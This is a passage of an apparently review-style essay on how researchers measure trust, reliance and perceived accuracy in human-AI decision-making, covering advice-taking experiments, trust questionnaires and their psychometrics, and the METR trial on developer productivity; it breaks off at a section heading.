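# Subjective and objective measures of trust and reliance in human-AI decision-making

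## Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default before deciding on a loan. Researchers can ask people what they think of the system, which gives a subjective measure, mainly of trust, an attitude towards the system. They can also record what people do with the advice and compute an objective measure from the record, usually by comparing the decisions with a known correct answer. This measures reliance, the behaviour of acting on the system's advice, which psychologists who study automation often call dependence.

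A clinician's trust in a diagnostic tool may not match how much they rely on it. For example, one clinician might tell an interviewer that she trusts the tool, then override its suggestion of pneumonia that afternoon because she has examined the patient and is confident that it is heart failure. A colleague on the same ward might think the tool is mediocre but enter its diagnosis anyway, because he has a full waiting room and no time to work through the case himself. A questionnaire would suggest that she is the tool's supporter, while the log of decisions would suggest that he is. Both records would be accurate, but neither would show whether the patients got the right diagnosis.

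### The advice-taking experiment

Most experiments in this field simulate a simplified version of that ward. Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field's measures, describes the human as the judge and the AI as the source of advice. For each case, the experimenters know the task (such as a photograph of a mole), the advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer. Many experimenters plant errors in the advice, because a system that was nearly always right would give them few chances to see how people handle bad advice.

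In a one-step workflow, the person sees the task and the advice together. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) used this workflow in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. In the study, 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short fictional cases. Each case appeared on the same screen as an AI recommendation, which the participant chose to accept or reject. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong.

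In a two-step workflow, a person first records a decision alone, then sees the advice and may revise. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used this workflow in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 sets of skin-lesion images. For each set, the dermatologist rated the lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could move the slider again. For example, a dermatologist who had chosen 70 and saw the AI's rating of 83 might keep the original rating or raise it slightly. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24 sets.

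The first answer shows what the person would have done without help. Because the dermatologists gave one, we can tell whether the advice changed their minds or merely matched what they already thought. We can't tell this when one of Choudhury's nurses accepts a correct recommendation. But asking for a first answer also changes how people treat the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with veterinary radiologists, found that their diagnoses agreed with the AI more often when they saw its findings immediately than when they had to commit to a provisional reading first, even where the AI was inaccurate. The radiologists also did marginally better when they saw the findings immediately, so the extra agreement was not all error, and they rated the tool as more useful.

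Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow the right advice. Of these, 20 used the two-step order and 4 showed the advice at once (some used both). If the veterinary radiologists are typical, most of this evidence comes from the order in which people hold on to their own view.

### What "trust" means here

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is therefore specific to a goal, so a clinician may trust a tool to detect fractures but not to estimate when they occurred. The definition excludes cases without uncertainty, such as a sum the user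 can check at a glance, and cases without vulnerability, such as a decision that would not harm the user if it were wrong.

Lee and See also wrote that "Trust guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", a claim central to the rest of this subject. They drew on a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about something shape an attitude towards it, the attitude helps to form an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust in a system is the attitude and reliance on it is the behaviour, so other factors can intervene at each link between them. A person may trust a system but not intend to use it because switching it on is too much trouble, or she may intend to use it but run out of time.

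Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. In Wisniewski and colleagues' example of a navigation system, the attitude is that it will probably get you there on time, and the intention is a willingness to take the route it suggests. Recent papers still define trust as willingness, among them *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which contrasts it with reliance, meaning acting on the advice. The choice between attitude and intention makes fairly little difference to measurement, since trust comes before the act on either view. Other writers have defined trust as the act itself. Lee and See objected that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of trust from that of workload or self-confidence,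 and the objection seems hard to answer.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust or reliance, is a property of the system. It is the degree to which the system deserves trust for a given task. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, adopts a definition in which a machine is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning an explicit or understood expectation about what it will do, if it is capable of keeping to it. Air traffic controllers, for instance, may need collision calculations that are both correct and on time. A user's trust can rise while the system's trustworthiness stays the same. Miller objects that, in much of the research on explaining AI, experimenters treat a rise in trust as a success without knowing whether the model deserved it. The goal should be calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual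 trustworthiness.

Reliance, like trust, can fail to match what a system can do. In their 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance misuse, and neglect or underuse disuse. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly results from false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

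These terms describe how someone uses a machine in general. Studies of AI advice usually assess reliance case by case, with over-reliance meaning that a person accepts wrong advice and under-reliance that they reject correct advice. An operator who sensibly delegates to a system that is right 95% of the time will therefore still over-rely on it in some cases.

### What else decides whether people rely

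Of the other influences, self-confidence has been studied the longest. Lee and See report that operators tend to choose manual control when they have high self-confidence and low trust in the system, and that low self-confidence makes them more inclined to use automation. In three experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. The clinician who overrides a tool she trusts fits this pattern because she trusts her own examination more. Among Küper's dermatologists, however, confidence in their first answer made no difference to the link between trust and reliance, though Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from how near the slider was to either end instead of asking about it.

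The evidence is mixed on whether workload, which seems the obvious explanation for her colleague's behaviour, affects how much people use automation. When Patton made a warehouse task harder, people did not use the automation more. In a ship-detection task, use differed only between the easiest and the hardest level, and a third experiment suggested that the workload people felt did influence use. Findings on time pressure also conflict. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and the experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Yet *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites earlier work in which people were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's when they had more time.

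The conflict may come from a difference in workflow. The pathologists had made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so adopting the AI's figure was the quick option, whereas someone who has just committed to an answer can save time by keeping it. This is a guess, but it would mean that people in a hurry tend to choose whichever option takes less effort, whether that is the AI's answer or their own.

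Effort can also be social. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who rated teaching assistants as knowledgeable but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI systems were unreliable but used them constantly. One called the AI "terrible at math", but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that it happens, and that "reliance" can mean turning to a system as well as accepting a particular answer from it.

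*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) put some participants under pressure by making errors cost money. These participants used the AI's advice somewhat less well, even though they spent on average 40% longer on their initial decision and 10% longer considering the advice. The effect was weak, but it ran against the hypothesis that higher stakes would make people more careful with advice.

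Miller makes free choice a requirement for any behavioural test of trust, arguing that a person who has to use the machine has not accepted any risk. If a hospital requires nurses to follow an alert unless a doctor signs off, a high rate of compliance reflects the rule and is very little evidence of what the nurses think of the alert. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, insisted on having the authority to override AI. One nurse who put her trust in AI at 50% said that she still went through the reasoning herself.

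### Is reliance a kind of trust?

Researchers have often not kept measures of trust and reliance apart, even though reliance has many influences besides trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compared two experiments in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, which aims to make AI outputs understandable to people. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan had asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and reported that heatmaps and example-based explanations increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues had shown people an algorithm for university admissions and reported that explanations did not change trust, which they measured with a survey scale.

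The two results may not contradict each other, because explanations could make people follow a system more often without changing their opinion of it. A reader who does see a contradiction may look for its cause in the difference between hotels and universities.

Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and reliance need different kinds of measures. Researchers cannot observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they need people's own reports of it, normally from a questionnaire with several items whose scores they combine. Reliance is observable behaviour, so they can count how often it occurs or calculate how far a person moved towards the advice. Confusing the two leads researchers to conclude wrongly that people who report high trust will rely on the system, or that people who often rely on it must trust it.

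Some researchers instead call reliance "behavioural" or "demonstrated" trust, to distinguish it from the "perceived" trust that people report. Miller does this, and Raees and Papangelis found the terms still in use in 2026. Miller argues, reasonably, that people's reports about themselves can be inaccurate, and that trust involves accepting a risk, which someone filling in a questionnaire has not done. The test Miller favours resembles a trust fall. Participants get to know a system, then choose, without seeing its answer, whether to hand it a task or do the task themselves. If something is at stake and the choice is free, handing over the task is decent evidence of trust.

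This behaviour is evidence of trust, however, only because the experimenter designed the study to make it so. Even then, participants who doubt their own ability may hand the task to a machine they think is poor. Outside such a study, the label "demonstrated trust" assumes that reliance shows trust, which is the point in dispute. The ward colleague who follows a tool he dislikes would be counted as demonstrating trust in it. Patton complains that researchers treat dependence and trust "as if they have a correlation of 1". The two sides differ less in practice than in vocabulary, since Miller, too, recommends collecting both ratings and choices.

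Even when trust and reliance are kept separate, the amount of reliance can be confused with its appropriateness. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from 2026, groups "appropriate reliance", higher acceptance rates and fewer overrides together as positive changes in clinicians' behaviour. But fewer overrides are an improvement only when the advice should have been followed. Whether users trust a system, whether they rely on it, and whether they rely on it appropriately are therefore three separate questions.

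Choudhury and colleagues' study of nurses and physicians has separate results for trust, how much participants used the AI, and how well they used it. Participants' initial trust in AI averaged 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little above the midpoint, and they later rated wrong recommendations about three quarters of a point lower than right ones. One of the three items behind these ratings asked how likely they were to act on the recommendation, so the trust score partly measures intention. They used the system a good deal, accepting 942 of 1,428 recommendations when 50 missing responses are counted as rejections, as Choudhury and colleagues did. They did not always use it well, accepting 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations and rejecting 112 of the 680 right ones.

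## Self-reported trust and the questionnaires that measure it

A trust score, such as the average of 4.37 among Choudhury's nurses and physicians, means little unless we know what questions they answered. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires, also called scales. People typically rate each item, a short statement, from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings into a score. A 2021 review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) counted 30 scales for trust in automation, in addition to many single questions.

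### The main instruments

Researchers most often measure self-reported trust with a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve items, five about distrust and seven about trust, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the scale from a list of words, as they describe in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a technical report for the US Air Force. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to narrow the list down to 96 words, including "betray", "loyalty" and "reliability". Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. In a third experiment, participants judged how similar pairs of words were, and the team used a statistical method to sort the words into twelve clusters, each of which became a questionnaire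 item. None of the participants in these experiments rated an actual machine. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), which assesses questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, complain that the developers did not report how they turned the words into statements. They also could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before publication.

The table sets the checklist beside its main alternatives.

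| Instrument | Items | Subscales | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's checklist (2000) | 12 | None intended | "The system is deceptive" |
| Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale (2000) | 25 | Reliability; technical competence; understandability; faith; personal attachment | "I like using the system for decision making" |
| Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) | 19 | Reliability and competence; understandability and predictability; familiarity; intention of developers; propensity to trust; trust in automation | "The developers are trustworthy" |
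| Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST (2020) | 9 | System performance; system understanding | In paraphrase: the user understands the system's limitations |
| Single item | 1 | None | "I trust this AI" |

These instruments measure noticeably different things. Someone can like using a system, as in Madsen and Gregor's sample item, without expecting much from it. TOAST scores partly reflect how well users understand the system, so a user who knows exactly how poorly a tool performs could still score fairly well. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out that many scales combine statements of trust with judgements of the qualities that would justify it, such as reliability. They doubt that researchers can or should separate the two. That seems right for reliability, since trusting a system is mostly believing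 that it works, but it is less convincing for liking or familiarity.

### A general tendency, or trust in one system

Some people trust machines in general more readily than others do. Psychologists call this fairly stable tendency trait trust, or propensity to trust, and distinguish it from state trust, which is trust in a particular system at a particular time. Körber's questionnaire, as listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), measures both. It includes the trait item "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" and the state item "The system works reliably". Averaging all 19 items would therefore mix people's opinion of the system being studied with opinions about machines that they held before the study.

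Trusting machines is also different from trusting people. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* covers four studies led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Scores on the Jian checklist generally rose with people's tendency to trust machines but mostly had no significant relationship with their tendency to trust other humans. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two tendencies in England (1 would be a perfect correlation).

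*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measured both trait and state trust. Seventeen military aviators completed a questionnaire on their propensity to trust technology (trait trust), then filled in the Jian checklist after each of four simulated flight tasks (state trust). Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust, though with so few participants the result only just reached statistical significance. Neither score predicted how much they used the automation, a problem that a later section discusses.

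How much each kind of trust contributes to an answer depends on when people are asked. Before using a system, they can draw only on their general tendency to trust and on what they have heard about the system. Straight after a trial, they can also draw on how it just performed. A questionnaire at the end of a long task produces a summary, which can hide how trust changed during the task.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, had students identify 96 ships through a simulated periscope with help from an automated adviser. The adviser was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The students completed the TOAST trust questionnaire only once, after the last ship. A student who had trusted the adviser completely in clear weather and not at all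 in fog, which would have been ideal, might therefore have given it the same middling score as one who had half-trusted it throughout.

Giving people a twelve-item questionnaire more often interrupts the task more and may change how they treat the system. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) pooled six US Army studies that used the Jian checklist repeatedly, in one case 22 times. The researchers discarded 101 of 604 questionnaires. Some were incomplete or came from the experimenters' stand-ins, but in others people had given the same answer to all twelve items, contradicted themselves or finished in under six seconds.

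### Reliability, factor structure and validity

A scale is reliable if its results are consistent. Researchers usually check whether people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, and summarise this as Cronbach's alpha, for which anything above 0.8 counts as good. In its standardised form,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between them. Alpha therefore rises when items agree more closely, but also when there are simply more of them.

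Factor structure describes which items' answers tend to vary together. If every item reflects one attitude, the answers should form a single group, or factor. Two factors suggest that the scale measures two things or that the items' wording has split the answers. Construct validity is the hardest property to establish, because it concerns whether the scores reflect trust at all. Scores on a valid trust scale should be higher for a system that works well, correlate with other measures of trust, and correlate less with measures of something else, such as mood.

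The Jian checklist is highly reliable, with an alpha of 0.94 in the first two CSIRO-led studies. The CSIRO team also found two factors, but they argued that such high consistency suggests the items measure a similar construct, and kept using one overall score. This argument is weak because a scale can contain two groups of items and still have excellent reliability. In Wright and colleagues' pooled data, the seven trust items correlate with one another at about 0.76 on average and the five distrust items at about 0.64, while correlations between the two groups average only 0.41. The alpha calculated from all twelve items is still about 0.94.

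Part of that reliability also comes from items that repeat each other. The items on whether the system is dependable and whether it is reliable correlate at 0.90 in the Army data, so people are more or less answering the same question twice. Wright and colleagues suggest shortening the checklist and perhaps dropping its last item, which covers familiarity with the system and fits poorly with the rest.

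In the largest test of validity for AI, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On the trust items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00. The scores also correlated strongly with another trust questionnaire and only moderately with positive mood, as they should if the items measure trust and not just mood.

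The CSIRO-led studies, which used written scenarios, found similarly large differences for a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant and a medical app. This is decent evidence that checklist scores respond to performance, but the contrasts were extreme. A single question about whether people liked the chatbot would probably have shown similar differences. Participants also had nothing at stake when watching a video or reading a scenario, although Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability.

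### Do scores on the checklist run high?

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues) tested whether the Jian checklist biases people's answers, and found that the original version skews them towards positive ratings. A score a little above the midpoint is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system. Comparisons within a study are safer, because a bias that affects both conditions equally cancels out.

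The standard way of scoring the checklist also raises the overall score. Jian's team intended researchers to reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all twelve items. Scharowski's participants gave the good chatbot 4.57 on trust and 2.31 on distrust. The distrust score reverses to 5.69, which brings the twelve-item average to 5.04, about half a point above the score for trust alone. People are reluctant to call a chatbot deceptive or underhanded, and under standard scoring this reluctance counts as trust. The bad chatbot's score also rises by half a point, so the difference between the two hardly changes.

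### Is distrust the low end of trust?

Reversing the distrust items makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian's team concluded that it is, because ratings of trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95. But this correlation is across words, so it shows that words people associate with trust are words they do not associate with distrust. It cannot show that a person who trusts a particular machine more must distrust it less.

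Two factors have fitted people's ratings of actual or described systems better than one. Randall Spain and colleagues found this with 60 students in 2008, and the Army and CSIRO-led analyses had the same result. Scharowski and colleagues compared the two models on several measures of fit. On one, which should be below 0.06, the single-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103, so the two-factor model fitted better but still not well. In the Army data, the two factors correlated at between 0.56 and 0.69 after reversal, so they are related but far from identical.

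In the Jian checklist, all the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive. People may answer negative statements differently whatever the subject, and this alone could produce a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened with usability questionnaires, and the CSIRO team could not rule it out either. To tell whether the second factor reflects distrust or only the wording, researchers would need some items that express trust in negative words and some that express distrust in positive ones.

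Scharowski and colleagues answer that theory supports the distinction. In their example, a user may have good reason to trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust it for scientific references, and so be high in both trust and distrust. I don't think this example needs a second factor. If trust is specific to a goal, as Lee and See's definition implies, the user has high trust for one task and low trust for the other, and separate questions about each task would show the difference.

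Their example of the newcomer is stronger. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have no grounds for either trust or distrust and might rate all twelve items 2, which gives a traditional total of 3.7. The poetry lover who rates every item 6 would get 4.3. Both totals are close to the midpoint, so a reader could not tell ignorance from mixed experience.

The practical benefit of separate trust and distrust scores is less certain. Wright and colleagues reanalysed a study of 20 people and found that trust scores were related to how reliable people thought the agent was in all four trials, while distrust scores were significantly related to it in only one. The study is small to base a general rule on. Still, reporting both scores takes no extra effort and lets readers calculate the total, whereas they can't recover the two scores from a total alone.

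### Scales for generative AI

The older questionnaires come from a time when automation mostly meant control systems and alarms. Developers of newer ones argue that people also relate to chatbots socially. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, assembled 72 items from earlier scales, interviews and focus groups, then tested them on 1,546 people in China and the United States. They kept 22 items and checked them on a further 1,426 people. The items form four factors:

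- affective trust ("AI is my close friend")
- competence trust ("The AI is reliable")
- benevolence and integrity, which includes confiding in the AI
- perceived risk, which includes Jian's item about deception

The statistical work is careful and the four factors fit well, but it is more doubtful whether all four measure trust. A person can feel close to a chatbot without expecting it to help with anything important, and overall scores on the scale correlated at 0.38 with self-reported addiction to generative AI. A researcher who wants to know whether users expect correct answers would do better to report the competence factor separately.

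*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) starts with 14 pilot items covering competence, benevolence, integrity, social and emotional responsiveness, and transparency and verifiability. The last domain includes whether the system provides sources that users can trace. It has no counterpart among Sun's four factors and seems a useful addition for systems that can invent references. Everett and colleagues list another scale for generative AI, with nine items on benevolence, competence and reciprocity. Three studies could therefore all report "trust in generative AI" but measure rather different things.

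Comparing trust scores between countries is harder still, because averages are comparable only if people with the same level of trust would answer an item the same way in each country, a property called measurement invariance. Sun and colleagues found the same factors in China and the United States, and items were related to them similarly. But equally trusting people in the two countries would rate some items differently. The team could account for these differences in a statistical model, but a comparison of raw averages would not.

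### Shortened, reworded and home-made scales

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Such substitutions can matter because the words used for a technology affect how people judge it. Scharowski and colleagues made a similar change to the Jian checklist, but they then tested the modified version, which few others do. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the checklist's use across studies, warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated measure by altering its components.

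Removing items can change what a score means, even when researchers do it well. The CSIRO-led team wanted a version short enough to use repeatedly, so they chose the three items that performed best statistically, which cover whether people feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and think they can trust it. The short form had an alpha of 0.97, and scores on it fell when a scenario described an assistant with poor integrity, although none of the three items mentions integrity. It therefore seems good at detecting a drop in trust, but it cannot show whether people thought the assistant was incompetent or dishonest, which the full checklist at least has items for.

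A single item has the same limitation, and its internal consistency can't be checked. It may be all that researchers can fit between trials, and it is probably adequate for following one group over an hour. Combining studies is harder. Suppose trust averages 5.0 in a study of a medical tool and 4.5 in a study of a chatbot. The good chatbot in Scharowski's experiment would have scored within a tenth of a point of either average, depending on whether the researchers included the distrust items. If one team also wrote its own questions, as Choudhury's did when it counted willingness to act on a recommendation as part of trust, the gap could have almost any cause.

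### Can people trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers think that measuring trust in AI rests on a category mistake. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, trusting people means counting on their good will, or on their responding to a commitment they have made. An AI system has no good will and makes no commitments, so we can rely on it, as we rely on a chair, but we cannot trust it. One critic has called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". If this is right, "trust" is a misleading name for what the questionnaires measure, which is how well people expect a machine to work.

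Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as things to trust even if philosophers are right that they shouldn't. They cite a preprint in which participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This evidence is fairly weak, since people also talk of trusting a ladder without thinking it has good will. But researchers can measure trust in machines whether or not people see good will in them, because Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation that the system will help someone reach a goal. Scores that fall sharply when a chatbot gets simple facts wrong must reflect roughly that kind of attitude, and they would be the same if researchers called it "expected helpfulness".

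The objection is stronger against some items. One of Sun's items, adapted for AI from research on trust between people, concerns whether the AI would disapprove of how someone had handled a situation, and ends "he/she would not criticize me in front of other people". A respondent who disagrees may believe that the AI would criticise them, or may believe that it is incapable of holding back out of kindness. Either belief would produce the same low score, but only the first reflects how much the respondent trusts the AI.

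## Perceived accuracy, perceived usefulness and intention to use

Researchers often ask people how accurate a system is, how much it helps, or whether they would use it again, and treat the answers as signs of trust. A record could confirm or contradict each of these answers. Trust scores can't be checked this way, because no fact about a system corresponds to 4.37 on a seven-point scale.

| Self-report | Typical question | Record that would test it |
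|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | What share of the system's answers are correct? | The system's score on the same cases |
| Perceived usefulness | How much faster do you work with it? | The time that comparable work takes with and without it |
| Usage intention | Would you use it in future? | Logs of later use |

Some of these records are much harder to get than others. Anyone with the correct answers can score a system's accuracy in minutes, but a person's first attempt at a given task can be observed only once.

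### Believed and actual accuracy

If a user believes that a tool is right 90% of the time and it is actually right 80% of the time, she overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points. This comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same cases, and she may have seen very few. If each user sees ten cases, a tool that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer right for about one user in eight. A user who sees it get six right and puts its accuracy at 60% is correct about those ten cases but underestimates the tool's overall accuracy.

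Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) distinguished a model's stated accuracy, the figure experimenters give participants, from its observed accuracy, how often participants see it get the answer right. Both affected people's trust in the model, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) summarises controlled studies in which observed accuracy often outweighed stated accuracy, both in what people reported and in how far they relied on the system. Giving observed accuracy more weight is sensible when people have seen many cases, but after ten cases the stated figure may well be the better guide.

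Chatbot users often see only an answer and an explanation, and must judge from these whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this by comparing their confidence in each answer with the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did.

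In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. People's confidence then came closer to the actual accuracy of all three models, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, so the size of the original overestimate is mostly of historical interest. But the experiment shows that perceived accuracy depends partly on how an answer is worded, so a researcher who finds that users overrate a chatbot may be measuring the effect of its wording.

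A correct belief about an adviser's overall accuracy can also be of little use. In Carter's ship-identification study, where the adviser's accuracy depended on the weather, a student who estimated it at 50% overall could be about right and still not know when to follow the advice. To find out whether students know this, researchers need a judgement about each case, which raises scoring problems that a later section discusses.

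### Trust, trustworthiness and accuracy on three sliders

Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people, chosen to represent the United Kingdom's population, to each judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. With each image, participants saw a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its estimated accuracy on separate sliders from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus.

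The three ratings were almost interchangeable. Trust correlated with trustworthiness at 0.93 and with estimated accuracy at 0.87, and trustworthiness correlated with estimated accuracy at 0.91. The researchers merged trust and trustworthiness into one measure for the rest of their analysis. They doubt that people can reliably tell the three concepts apart without guidance.

Correlations this high could mean that the sliders measure one construct, or that people have a habit of answering similar questions in the same way. One such habit, giving high ratings to everything, does not fit the data well. It would make a person's ratings of different predictions agree closely, but the reliability of each slider across the 15 predictions was only about 0.8. By the formula for alpha in the previous section, this implies an average correlation of about 0.2 between ratings of any two predictions. People's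 ratings therefore varied a good deal from one lesion to the next, and the three sliders must have varied together.

Participants therefore seem to have formed one impression of each prediction and used it to answer all three questions. They may have done this because the questions looked alike and they wanted to finish quickly. Or their answers may have been sincere, since trusting a single prediction about a stranger's mole is hard to distinguish from expecting it to be right. A mistake would not hurt the participants, so the vulnerability that separates trust from expectation was missing.

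An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the stakes without changing the evidence. People could rate the same prediction about a mole twice, once as a library image and once as if the mole were their own. Their estimate of the prediction's accuracy should stay the same, but their trust could fall if trust means willingness to depend on the prediction. If both ratings fell together, that would suggest habit.

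Existing data weakly suggest that the ratings are not identical. When Ventura and colleagues accounted for what participants had learned about the system beforehand, people's general propensity to trust still predicted their trust ratings but no longer significantly predicted their accuracy estimates. This evidence is weak because one result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is tiny.

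The format of the question mattered more than whether it asked about trust or accuracy. Participants saw one of five sets of predictions, which differed in quality. The set they saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings and 6.8% of the variation in their accuracy estimates, but only 0.2% of the variation in a 30-item trust questionnaire completed at the end. Replacing "trust" with "accuracy" on a slider may therefore change very little, but replacing the slider with a questionnaire gives a measure that hardly responds to what people have just seen.

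Participants' accuracy estimates averaged 72%, and in four of the five groups the average did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions they had seen. This may not reflect good judgement, because the researchers never told participants which predictions were right and suspect that the match was partly chance. A group's average can also be accurate when most of its members' estimates are not. Judgements did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising without feedback.

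If a study has room for only one of these sliders, estimated accuracy is the one to keep. It has a correct answer, so researchers can pay participants for getting close to it. It measures what users expect from a system, which can show that they have been misled about its quality. It does not show whether they would act on the system's advice, because that also depends on how far they trust their own judgement.

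### Does the AI save time?

Perceived usefulness is harder to check. A programmer may know that a task took her two hours with AI, but she can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with a randomised trial for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers in the trial had an average of five years' experience on the software projects they were working on. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

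The developers completed 246 tasks. The researchers measured the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

and adjusted it for the forecast difficulty of the tasks, because those with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that they had needed about 80 minutes, but they had needed about 119.

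The task times behind these figures were self-reported too, though Becker and colleagues could compare some of them with screen recordings. People can report fairly accurately how long they spent on a task they have just finished. The developers could also predict how long a task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they went wrong when they had to compare the work they had done with work they had not done.

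It is less clear why their errors favoured AI. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and people may think work took less time because it felt easier. Others noticed no difference in effort, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

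The METR study included only 16 developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimated what repeated trials might find if the effects of AI varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Results anywhere from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase would be credible, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. This is a good reason not to assume that AI slowed developers down elsewhere in early 2025. It is a much weaker reason to think these 16 judged their own speed correctly, because they reported a 20% saving, while METR's confidence interval for the effect on their own tasks runs from 2% to 39% longer.

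### Usefulness since the trial

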